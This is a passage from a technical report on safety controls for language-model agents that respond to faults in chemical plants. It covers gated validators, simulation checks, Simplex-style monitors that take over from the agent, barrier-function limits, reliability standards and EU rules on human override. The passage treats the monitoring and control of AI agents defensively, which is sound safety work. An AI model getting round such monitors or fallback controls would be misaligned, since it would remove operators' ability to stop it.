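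Choosing better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that both made mistakes in the same places. These studies did not involve factory commands, but a plant should not treat agreement between two models as two independent checks.

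### Gates that a high score can't offset

ADMITBench, the framework whose authority levels appear earlier in this report, requires the agent to submit a structured record of its proposal. The record includes the evidence, the suspected fault, the checks the agent has made and a way to recover if the action fails. It then goes through five pass-or-fail gates.

| Gate | What it checks | Example of a failure on the reactor |
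|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid | The command names a valve that doesn't exist |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and trustworthy | The agent cites an hour-old water flow reading |
| T2 | The record addresses the relevant hazard | The agent ignores the risk of overheating |
| T3 | Authority and procedures allow the action | The agent tries to close the feed without approval |
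| T4 | The predicted consequences are acceptable | The simulation shows that the reactor will trip |

Proposals that pass all five receive a score, which Misra and colleagues calculate as

0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard + 0.20 × admissibility + 0.30 × consequences + 0.20 × usefulness

where each part runs from 0 to 1. If this were the only test, a proposal with no authority behind it but perfect marks elsewhere would score a respectable 0.80. Under ADMITBench it gets no score at all, because it failed T3. A further stage, T6, keeps the records that a reviewer needs to reconstruct the decision.

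The gates depend on a profile of the plant that people must write. If the profile omits a hazard or contains a wrong limit, a dangerous action can pass every gate. Misra and colleagues have published profiles for a cooled reactor and a distillation column. Both come from their own project, so they are weak evidence that other engineers could write equally good profiles for other plants.

### Comparing the validators

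Vyas and Mercangöz compared these checks in OperAItor, their simulated chemical plant. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates out about four tonnes of acetone an hour. Eight controllers hold the plant at its setpoints, and five pumps have standbys. Eleven protective functions, six of which stop the plant, work independently of the agent.

The researchers created 20 scenarios from ten faults, such as failed pumps, a stuck heater and a leaking drum. Half the scenarios had one fault and half had two or three. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios stopped the plant. In those 18, the faults lasted at least ten minutes past the point where the unattended plant would have stopped, so the agent couldn't succeed just by waiting.

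The agent could start standby pumps, change setpoints or the production rate, use a few auxiliary systems such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It had up to four attempts at each decision. If all four failed, the plant normally received no new command, but the digital twin could choose the best of the failed proposals if the simulation showed an improvement over doing nothing.

Four language models each ran the agent with five validation set-ups. Even the set-up with no validator rejected commands that the plant's software couldn't carry out. The table shows how many scenarios out of 20 ended in a stop.

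| Validation | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Rule gates T0 to T3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Rule gates plus simulation, T0 to T4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

In the first four columns, the agent made one decision per fault episode and another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. The three larger models each had seven stops without validation and between five and eight with it, compared with 18 when there was no agent, so nearly all of the improvement came from having an agent. Validation changed their totals by two at most, sometimes for the worse, and each combination ran only once per scenario, so these differences could easily be luck.

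Seven scenarios were too hard for most set-ups, which probably explains why the number seven appears so often. Three involved the leaking drum, and four involved a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the column back into liquid. For these four, Vyas and Mercangöz searched the permitted actions and found no single one that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination might have worked, but a validator can only choose among the proposals it receives. The best response may be to call an operator or shut the plant down in a controlled way.

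Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had 13 stops without validation and seven with the rule gates. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, it did nothing without validation but started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes with the gates. A gate can only block actions, so the structured record and the feedback on rejected proposals may have guided Llama to a usable command. The gated set-ups also used a language model for planning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the gates. With a language-model judge, Llama had 15 stops, two more than without validation.

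Validation seemed more useful when GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as it detected a fault. In one scenario, a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. The agent with no validator and the agent checked by a judge both kept cutting production and changing the pressure setpoint until they drained a drum elsewhere in the plant. Both stopped the plant about four hours into the run, after the original fault had gone. The action selected using the digital twin kept the plant running. Using the twin also kept the plant running in the drum-leak case described earlier, where the unvalidated agent had made the plant trip sooner. An agent that acts often has more chances to do harm, but the repeated-decision tests also used a different diagnosis method and different feedback, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

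The gates did not stop every bad proposal. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz used a program that deliberately made inadmissible proposals, and the gates blocked it in 12 of 20 cases. Four of the blocked proposals tried to bypass a protective function, six lacked the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure.

All four models are small. In Alhazmi's tests, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 kept its plant within limits in every run, with or without a validator. Strong models may still need one, though. A validator that blocked one disastrous command in 10,000 would be well worth having, but a test with 20 scenarios would almost certainly show no benefit.

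### When the simulation is wrong

OperAItor's digital twin used the same equations as the simulated plant and started from the plant's true state, including the faults, so the results show how useful a perfect prediction is. A real factory's twin would probably do worse, because its equations are only approximate and it has to estimate the state from sensors that may be wrong.

In the example reactor, a hidden error in the twin could lead the validator to accept a command that doesn't prevent a trip. Suppose the cooling has failed, the standby pump is away for repair, and the agent asks to close the feed at 88 °C. The twin assumes that 20% of the unreacted material reacts each minute, so it calculates that the vessel contains 50 kg of it. That is enough to heat the contents by another 10 °C, so the twin predicts a peak of 98 °C and the validator accepts the command. If the true figure is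 12%, the vessel contains 83 kg, which puts the temperature on course for about 105 °C, and the reactor trips.

Engineers would not notice this mistake during normal operation. With a steady feed of 10 kg a minute, 10 kg reacts each minute whichever figure is right, so the twin predicts the same heat as the reactor produces. To find the mistake, engineers would have to compare the two during a disturbance, such as a sudden change in feed, or analyse a sample from the vessel.

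A safety margin helps but leaves the agent less time to act. Suppose the errors in the twin's past predictions of peak temperature had a standard deviation of 2 °C. A validator that allows for three standard deviations would accept only predicted peaks up to 94 °C. The agent would then have to close the feed before the temperature passes 84 °C, which happens half a minute after it crosses the threshold.

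Vyas and colleagues also recommend comparing the prediction with the plant's actual behaviour once a slow action has begun. On the reactor, this would give a late warning. Five minutes after the feed closed, the temperature would be only about 1 °C above the prediction, which is within its normal variation. After eight minutes, the gap would exceed 2 °C, with about two minutes left before the trip.

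Validation causes another error because a real plant keeps changing while the validator works. Vyas and Mercangöz paused their simulated plant while the agent and validator ran. GPT-5 nano took eight seconds per decision without validation and 118 with the digital twin, while Mistral 7B took 405 seconds with the twin on the researchers' own computer. In 405 seconds, the example reactor would warm from 83 °C to 96.5 °C, so the validator would have approved the command for a much cooler reactor. A twin for a real plant should start its prediction from the state expected when the command arrives.

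*Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single check can be enough, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Software can compare a plan with site policy before it reads any sensor. It needs current readings to tell whether the plant's condition allows the agent to act, and it can confirm that the plant is responding safely only while the action is under way. This is a position paper, but the reactor example supports its argument, because even a careful check at 88 °C can't replace watching the temperature afterwards.

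### Letting a simple controller take over

Runtime assurance checks a system while it runs and intervenes only when necessary. Its best-known form, the Simplex design, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, trusted one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates Simplex to about 20 years earlier and describes it as a design for process control.

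*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The complex controller here was a human, but the same design can supervise software.

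On the example reactor, the trusted controller could be a programmed rule that starts the standby pump and closes the feed. At each step:

1. A monitor reads the state of the plant and the agent's proposed command.
2. It predicts the next state if the command goes ahead.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, the command passes.
4. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

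The third step is stricter than checking that the plant is within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Much the same is true of a reactor at 99 °C with no cooling, which is still below its trip temperature but can't be kept there.

With this design, engineers don't have to prove anything about the language model. They can replace it without repeating the proof, as long as the plant, the monitor and the trusted controller stay the same. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the fallback controller needs no advance proof if software checks its planned actions while the system runs. The system can then always follow the last plan that passed. Engineers still have to verify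 the checking software.

Designers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger recedes, the agent and the fallback may alternate, opening and closing the feed every few minutes. A latched takeover lasts until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's reset. For a reactor with an undiagnosed fault, latching seems the better choice.

Plant operators who lose several batches to unnecessary takeovers might switch off the system responsible. While the F-16 system was in development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and recover at the last moment they found comfortable. The designers used these flights to set a standard under which an automatic recovery didn't count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds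 to spare.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function gives the monitor a precise rule for when to intervene. Engineers choose a function h that is positive while the plant is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For the reactor's trip temperature, the simplest choice is

h = 100 − T

where T is the temperature. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) gives the rule for a system that takes readings at intervals:

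h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

With γ = 0.2 and one reading a minute, the margin may shrink by at most 20% a minute.

| Temperature now | Margin now | Smallest margin allowed next | Highest reading allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 20 | 16 | 84 °C |
| 90 °C | 10 | 8 | 92 °C |
| 95 °C | 5 | 4 | 96 °C |
| 99 °C | 1 | 0.8 | 99.2 °C |

At 90 °C, a predicted rise of 2 °C just passes the check. At 95 °C, the same rise would take the reactor to 97 °C, above the permitted 96 °C, so the trusted controller takes over. If the pump fails and the readings go 80, 82, 84 °C and so on, the controller takes over at 92 °C, four minutes before the trip.

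If every step keeps at least 80% of the margin, then after n steps at least 0.8ⁿ of the original margin remains. This fraction shrinks but never reaches zero, so the temperature never reaches 100 °C. A smaller γ makes the monitor intervene earlier and keeps the plant further from the limit.

However, the plant must always have a permitted action that satisfies the rule. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a barrier function. The reactor meets the condition if the standby pump works and restores the cooling at once. But if the pump is away for repair, the fallback can only close the feed. At 92 °C, the 50 kg of unreacted material would still heat the contents by 10 °C, to 102 °C, and the reactor would trip. So h = 100 − T is the wrong function for a reactor with no spare cooling.

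A better function counts the heat still stored in the material:

h = 100 − (T + 0.2 × M)

where M is the unreacted material in kilograms. In normal operation, h is 100 − (80 + 10) = 10. When the cooling fails, h falls by 2 each minute while the feed stays open. The first fall, from 10 to 8, just passes. The next would be from 8 to 6, below the permitted 6.4, so the fallback closes the feed at 82 °C. From then on, each kilogram that reacts raises T by exactly as much as it lowers 0.2 × M, so h stays at 8. The temperature peaks at 92 °C, and the reactor doesn't trip.

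The monitor doesn't always have to hand over control. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts switching to a fallback with making the smallest change to the requested action that satisfies the rule, which avoids abrupt switches. Suppose a production agent asks to raise the reactor's feed from 10 to 25 kg a minute while the cooling works normally. Under the second function, M may rise by at most 10 kg in the next minute. Since 10 kg reacts in that time, the monitor would reduce the request to 20 kg a minute. If the feed stayed there, a later cooling failure would take the reactor to exactly 100 °C, so engineers would be wise to set the limit a few degrees below the trip.

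### When the guarantee fails

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real plant differs significantly from that model. In the accelerating runaway described earlier, the reactor is warming by 4 °C a minute at 90 °C. A monitor that used h = 100 − T and expected 2 °C a minute would let the agent continue, and the next reading would be 94.7 °C instead of the expected 92 °C. The takeover would then come only 48 seconds before the trip.

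Part of that problem comes from checking only once a minute. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) addresses this by calculating the largest possible change before the next reading and requiring the rule to hold until that reading. This works if the engineers' estimate of the largest change is right. More frequent readings also help, because less can happen between them.

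The proof also assumes that the monitor's readings are accurate. If its sensor sticks at 80 °C, the calculated margin stays at 20 while the reactor overheats, and the takeover never happens.

Because identical sensors can fail together, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different methods or types of sensor. The reactor's monitor should also get its readings directly from the sensors, not through the agent.

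The F-16 system does not start a recovery when a sensor it needs has failed, because a manoeuvre based on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground. This makes sense with a pilot in the cockpit, but on an unattended reactor, a monitor that didn't act would leave the agent in control when nobody could trust the readings. If closing the feed is safe whichever sensor is right, the monitor should close it and call an operator.

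The monitor and fallback must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the agent crashes a computer it shares with the monitor, the monitor stops too. The monitor and fallback should therefore run on a separate controller with its own power supply.

Finally, the fallback equipment has to work when the monitor switches to it. A standby pump that has sat idle for a year may not start, and a pump that takes a minute to restore the flow lets the reactor warm by another 2 °C. Staff can check both by forcing a takeover during normal production and timing how long the water takes to reach full flow.

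## Can an AI agent count as a safety system?

A response agent built on a language model can't realistically count as a safety system under the main industrial standards, because its developers have no accepted way to show that it will work when needed. Machine-learning software is more likely to qualify in narrow tasks, such as detecting a person near a machine.

An agent outside the safety system still affects safety because it changes how often the trip has to work. Even an agent that handled nine out of ten cooling failures would make the example reactor more dangerous if it caused new emergencies more often than about once every 11 years.

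### How engineers put a number on protection

A demand is an event that will cause harm unless a protection works. To estimate how often harm will occur, engineers multiply the demand rate by the protection's probability of failure on demand:

harm per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the example reactor's cooling fails once every ten years on average, and the trip fails once in 100 demands. The expected number of ruptures is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years.

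A trip often fails on demand because it broke earlier and nobody noticed. If the emergency valve sticks about once in 50 years and staff test it once a year, each fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the trip is unable to work 1% of the time. Testing twice a year would halve that. Lundteigen (2026) points out in the university textbook chapter *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that more frequent tests compensate for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable.

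IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels. Engineers assign a level to each protective function, such as "close the feed valve at 100 °C", rather than to the whole safety system.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
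| 1 | 1% to 10% | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

The reactor's trip, at exactly 1%, is at the reliable end of level 1. The last column is needed because the multiplication stops working when demands come more often than tests. With 20 demands a year, it would give 0.2 ruptures a year, but the valve sticks only 0.02 times a year, so it can't cause more ruptures than that.

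These probabilities leave out most design mistakes, so each level also has requirements for hardware, programming and staff. For example, programmers who use the text-based language to write a safety function for ABB's certified safety controller may not use loops, and the programming software will not load a program that breaks certain rules. A language-model agent that composes its own response is far from meeting requirements like these.

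Layer-of-protection analysis extends the multiplication to several layers. Engineers multiply the frequency of one cause by the failure probability of each independent layer, then compare the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. If the company tolerates one rupture in 100,000 years, ruptures would still be 100 times too frequent with the trip alone. Adding a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands would meet the target, because 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 ruptures per year.

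### What an agent does to the numbers

It is tempting to enter the agent as one more layer. If it handles 90% of cooling failures, its failure probability is 10%, and the expected ruptures with the trip fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year. But this calculation leaves out the demands that the agent creates. With them, the expected number of ruptures a year is

(D × (1 − a) + n) × P

where D is the number of cooling failures a year, a is the share that the agent handles, n is the number of new demands it causes each year, and P is the trip's probability of failure. A new demand here means a situation that would end in rupture if the trip failed. A needless shutdown of a healthy reactor doesn't count.

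| New demands caused by the agent | Ruptures per year | Compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | Ten times fewer |
| 0.01 a year | 0.0002 | Five times fewer |
| 0.09 a year | 0.001 | The same |
| 0.5 a year | 0.0051 | About five times more |

The agent helps only if n is smaller than a × D, which is 0.09 a year. Making the agent better at handling cooling failures would barely raise this limit, because even one that handled every failure would have to cause fewer than 0.1 new demands a year. On a reactor that rarely has an emergency, avoiding harm on ordinary days matters far more than improving the agent's response to emergencies.

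The agent could do harm on many ordinary days by responding dangerously to false alarms. At the 0.1% error rate considered earlier, a detector produces about 1,050 false alarms a year. To create fewer than 0.09 new demands a year, the agent could respond dangerously to at most one in about 12,000 of them. Alhazmi's simulations included only 60 runs where the right response was to do nothing, far too few to show that an agent meets this limit.

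The formula assumes that the trip stops emergencies caused by the agent as reliably as those caused by a failed pump, which may not be true. In the earlier example of two agents that cooled the reactor and doubled its feed, the vessel ruptured less than half a minute after reaching the trip temperature. Suppose one in 20 of the agent's new demands were too fast for the trip to stop. At the formula's break-even point of 0.09 new demands a year, we would then expect about 0.0055 ruptures a year, more than five times the number without an agent.

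### How much credit the process standard allows

IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the general standard, lets a company count an action by its ordinary control system as a layer of protection. However, the company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from it, which means assuming a failure probability of at least 10%. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that develops the standard, explains these rules in a podcast.

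Marszal's typical example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the control system turns the flame down to a minimum before the trip has to put it out, so the company avoids a long restart. Avoiding a restart is also the commercial reason for wanting a response agent, but here a fixed rule is enough.

To earn the full credit, the company must also show that the action addresses the specific hazard and is independent of the cause and the other layers. It must document and test the action, protect it from tampering and review any changes to it. A programmed rule that starts the standby pump could meet these conditions, but an agent that composes a new response each time would have difficulty meeting most of them.

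Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because so much passes through the control system. Marszal says that the committee considered a limit of one control-system item per accident scenario too restrictive and settled on two, counting the cause. Suppose a fault in the reactor's controller closes the cooling valve. The controller is the first item and the operator alarm on its screens is the second, so the company can't also take credit for an agent that works through the same system. A second copy of the agent wouldn't help, because two copies of a model would tend to make the same mistakes, and Marszal says that even a control system with a backup computer on standby isn't redundant for this purpose.

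According to Kenexis, another clause bars engineers from assuming that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about 0.088 times a year. This rate is also the upper limit for level 1 in the table, so a company that claims a lower one is in effect claiming that its control system is a safety system, and has to build it like one.

If engineers treat the agent as part of the control system, the two limits together mean that it barely reduces the expected number of ruptures in the example reactor. Even with the full tenfold credit and the lowest permitted failure rate, that number is (0.01 + 0.088) × 0.01 = 0.00098 a year, about 2% lower than without the agent.

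An agent would look better on a reactor with more emergencies. If the cooling failed once a year, the agent would cut the expected ruptures from 0.01 to about 0.0019 a year under the same assumptions. But a company whose pump fails that often should probably fix the pump first.

### How many demands would prove it

A company could avoid these limits only by showing that its agent is more reliable than they assume. The simplest evidence is a long run of demands without a failure. An agent that fails in 1% of demands has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of handling n independent demands without a failure. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. In general, at this confidence level, the number of successes needed is about three divided by the claimed failure probability.

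| Claimed failure probability | Demands needed without a failure | Time on one example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 290 years |
| Below 1% | 299 | 2,990 years |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 years |

A single failure would raise the middle figure from 299 to 473. Even 100 identical reactors would need about 30 years to produce 299 cooling failures.

The company must also show that the agent rarely causes new demands. To show with 95% confidence that the agent causes fewer than 0.09 a year, the company would need about 33 reactor-years without one. Ten reactors could provide this in just over three years, which is much more practical. But one year without a new demand on one reactor is compatible with a true rate of almost three a year.

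A simulator is much faster. At 54 seconds per run, the slowest average in the tests by Vyas and colleagues, 299 runs take about four and a half hours. But those tests repeated the same few faults, so the demands weren't independent.

The simulator also has to be right. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), recommends checking four things before relying on simulated tests: whether the tools suit the purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, have correct code and produce results that match reality. Engineers also need physical tests, partly to discover problems that nobody thought to simulate.

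A change of model or plant restarts the count, because the earlier successes came from a different system. If the company replaced the reactor's model twice a year, only one version in 20 would face a cooling failure. TR 5469 is a little less strict. It advises engineers to base the amount of retesting on the likely impact of a change, and to plan for such changes during development. This is sensible for conventional software with separate modules, but it is hard to know which behaviour a retrained model has kept.

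Conventional trips avoid most of this problem. Valve failures are close to random, so engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of many similar valves, including those at other plants. They can also test simple logic exhaustively. Lundteigen describes how plants keep classifying new failures and recalculating the probability of failure while the equipment is in use. An agent's errors depend on the situation, so a good record elsewhere is weak evidence of how it will handle a fault that is new to it.

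### What the standards say about AI

The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of design techniques. Fault correction is close to what a response agent does. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard recommends against the technique above level 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. Lundteigen reads the edition as not permitting AI at all. On either reading, a company would find it hard to justify an agent in the reactor's trip, though the blog post's reading does not rule one out at level 1.

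Lundteigen also explains why AI fits the standard badly. A learned system is hard to inspect and test, and it has no precise specification because developers define what it should do mostly through its training data. If those data were incomplete or its performance declines, it may also act unexpectedly and could make an emergency worse.

These objections are even stronger for a response agent than for most AI. A person detector has only two possible outputs, but the right response to a reactor fault depends on the state of the whole plant.

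TR 5469 is more permissive. It contains guidance but no requirements, and it classifies AI by where a company uses it. The reactor examples are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A model decides when to trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model checks the trip's sensor for faults |
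| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A model helps write the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A response agent changes the feed |
| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety system | A chatbot reads exported data |

TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which a response agent does. A company therefore still has to address safety even if it keeps the agent out of the trip. TR 5469 also assumes that a model at levels A to C doesn't go on learning while in use, so an agent that updated itself from each night's alarms would not fit.

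A separate scale sorts the technology into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. For class II, engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods, such as statistical tests and independent monitoring. For class III, nobody yet knows suitable methods. TR 5469 places deep-learning models in class II or III but does not classify language-model agents by name. An agent that can choose among trillions of combinations of settings appears to belong in class III.

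The authority table earlier in this report offers a way around that problem. If a gateway leaves the agent only 36 combinations of settings, and engineers can show that none of them creates a demand on the trip, the safety argument depends mainly on the gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, so existing standards can cover it. The company could then make a credible case that the agent does no harm, though it still couldn't claim that the agent will act when needed.

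IEC is close to replacing the 2010 edition. According to IEC (2026), the vote on the general part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the document is still in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new software part will add requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change (IEC, 2026).

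The draft general part of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, covers class I AI. It covers class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list class III software, although engineers may still assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs it. If a language-model agent belongs in class III, the new edition will provide no way to certify it as a safety function.

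TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into something companies can follow. ISO/IEC registered the first part, "Requirements", in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, a set of worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional protection around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions, according to BSI. A response agent falls under the second case if a conventional trip protects the equipment it controls.

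### The case for certifying narrow tasks

Engineers have changed their minds about new technology before. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays. According to Lundteigen, many specialists doubted that programmable controllers could replace them, because software was harder to inspect, could hide faults for years and was easy to change. The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998, and certified programmable controllers are now routine.

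This history supports certifying some learned components, but not a general agent. Programmable controllers won acceptance under strict limits on what a safety program may contain, such as ABB's ban on loops. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a fixed model with one task that has a clear right answer.

Detecting people is the best candidate for a safety function that AI could perform. TR 5469 notes that a task such as "detect every pedestrian" is hard to specify, but existing standards for protective sensors divide person detection into parts that engineers can measure. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. This requirement works for both learned and conventional detectors. A detector can also simply keep the machine stopped when the result is uncertain.

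The testing required is extensive but possible. In the earlier robot cell example, workers entered 2,500 times a year, and the camera missed a person on one visit in 1,000. A function used this often must have no more than about 0.088 dangerous failures a year to reach level 1. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, the camera may miss at most one visit in about 28,500. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 85,500 independent visits without a miss.

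One cell would need 34 years to provide them, but a manufacturer could collect recordings from hundreds of cells. It could also run a new version of the model on all the recordings within hours, so testing a change would take far less time than on the reactor. TR 5469 recommends this kind of large test database, sized according to the target failure rate and the required confidence.

Such a database stops providing independent evidence if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes. Thousands of recorded visits by the same workers in the same light also provide far less evidence than thousands of varied ones. TR 5469 suggests including extra examples of rare but serious situations, which in a robot cell might include someone kneeling behind a machine.

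People can also read too much into the certification of one component. TR 5469 describes TensorRT as certified. This Nvidia software converts trained models into a form that runs efficiently, so its certification supports confidence in how a machine runs the model, but it doesn't show that the model will recognise a kneeling worker. Test scores for agents need the same caution. Misra and colleagues state that a good ADMITBench result is not functional-safety certification.

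*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond narrow components and proposes a common framework for agents, modelled on the graded certification used in aviation and the car industry. The paper surveys four fields: power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputers, and communication networks. In all four, it found no adequate safety guarantees for unfamiliar conditions, no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness, and too little formal verification and monitoring during use. A grading scheme could organise this evidence once it exists, but an agent for rare reactor faults would still need hundreds of independent demands to earn even a modest grade by testing alone.

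## What do the law and official guidance require?

Laws written for ordinary machines and chemical plants already apply to a response agent. For example, they forbid unexpected machine starts whether a person, a timer or an AI model sends the command. European Union rules for machine learning in machinery start to apply in January 2027. The United States and Britain rely mainly on general workplace-safety law. The most direct official advice on language models is voluntary.

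### Advice from nine agencies

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published a guide to using AI in industrial control. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in this setting. They also warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

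The agencies are less strict about ordinary control. They say companies should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, which still allows some. Where AI changes control logic, they want points at which a person must intervene, such as when a second sensor disagrees. The NSA, the US intelligence agency that co-wrote the guide, summarises this as including a person in critical decisions (NSA, 2025).

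The guide doesn't precisely separate control decisions from safety decisions. On the example reactor, deciding when to trip is clearly a safety decision. Cutting the feed slightly to avoid a trip is harder to classify, because the aim is to protect production. In practice, the company should treat the agent's choices as safety decisions if the agent's worst permitted command could cause an emergency.

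The agencies also ask companies to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. An agent's commands can stay in effect after it is no longer in control, as in the earlier drain valve example, so the fallback plan must also specify whether to restore any setpoint the agent has lowered.

The agencies prefer systems that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An advisory agent can work this way, but a response agent conflicts with this recommendation because it needs a route back in to send commands. A company that installs a response agent anyway can still follow the agencies' advice on contracts, such as keeping the power to disable AI features and requiring the vendor to report signs that its AI may act wrongly.

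The guide is voluntary, but after an accident a court could treat it as evidence of the precautions a careful company would have considered.

### Europe's new rules for machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, not 14 January, the date in the first published text, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace-safety rules across Europe.

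The regulation covers powered equipment with moving parts, and its definition of a safety component now includes software. It mainly binds manufacturers. Several of its requirements bear directly on an agent that can start or adjust a machine:

- In automatic mode, a machine may restart without human intervention only if this doesn't create a hazardous situation.
- Operators must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to leave or prevent the start.
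- Stop controls take priority over start controls. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but may not cause one.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

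Defining the task and space is easy for a robot arm that moves parts between two conveyors, but much harder for a language-model agent meant to handle unforeseen faults. A closed list of permitted commands, like the example reactor's authority table, is probably the clearest way to define such an agent's task.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the European Union also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years. Authorities may request these records only to check that the machine complies with the regulation. An agent outside the safety system might not have to keep decision records, although investigators would want them after an accident.

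An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers who follow recognised EU standards can normally do their own assessments of other devices that detect people. A camera that uses machine learning to keep a robot still while someone is in its cell may therefore need an outside assessment, while a conventional light curtain may not.

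It is unclear whether a model with frozen weights counts as self-evolving. The regulation's introduction excludes software that can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model no longer learns, but nobody programmed its individual decisions. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such a model evolved during training and that this shows in its later behaviour. On that reading, most machine-learning components would face the stricter rules. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, since more products would need assessment. Until authorities settle the question, a manufacturer that assesses its own frozen model risks having to repeat the assessment.

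### What remains of the AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers of these systems to make human oversight possible. People must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and interrupt it. Perez quotes the last requirement as a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state.

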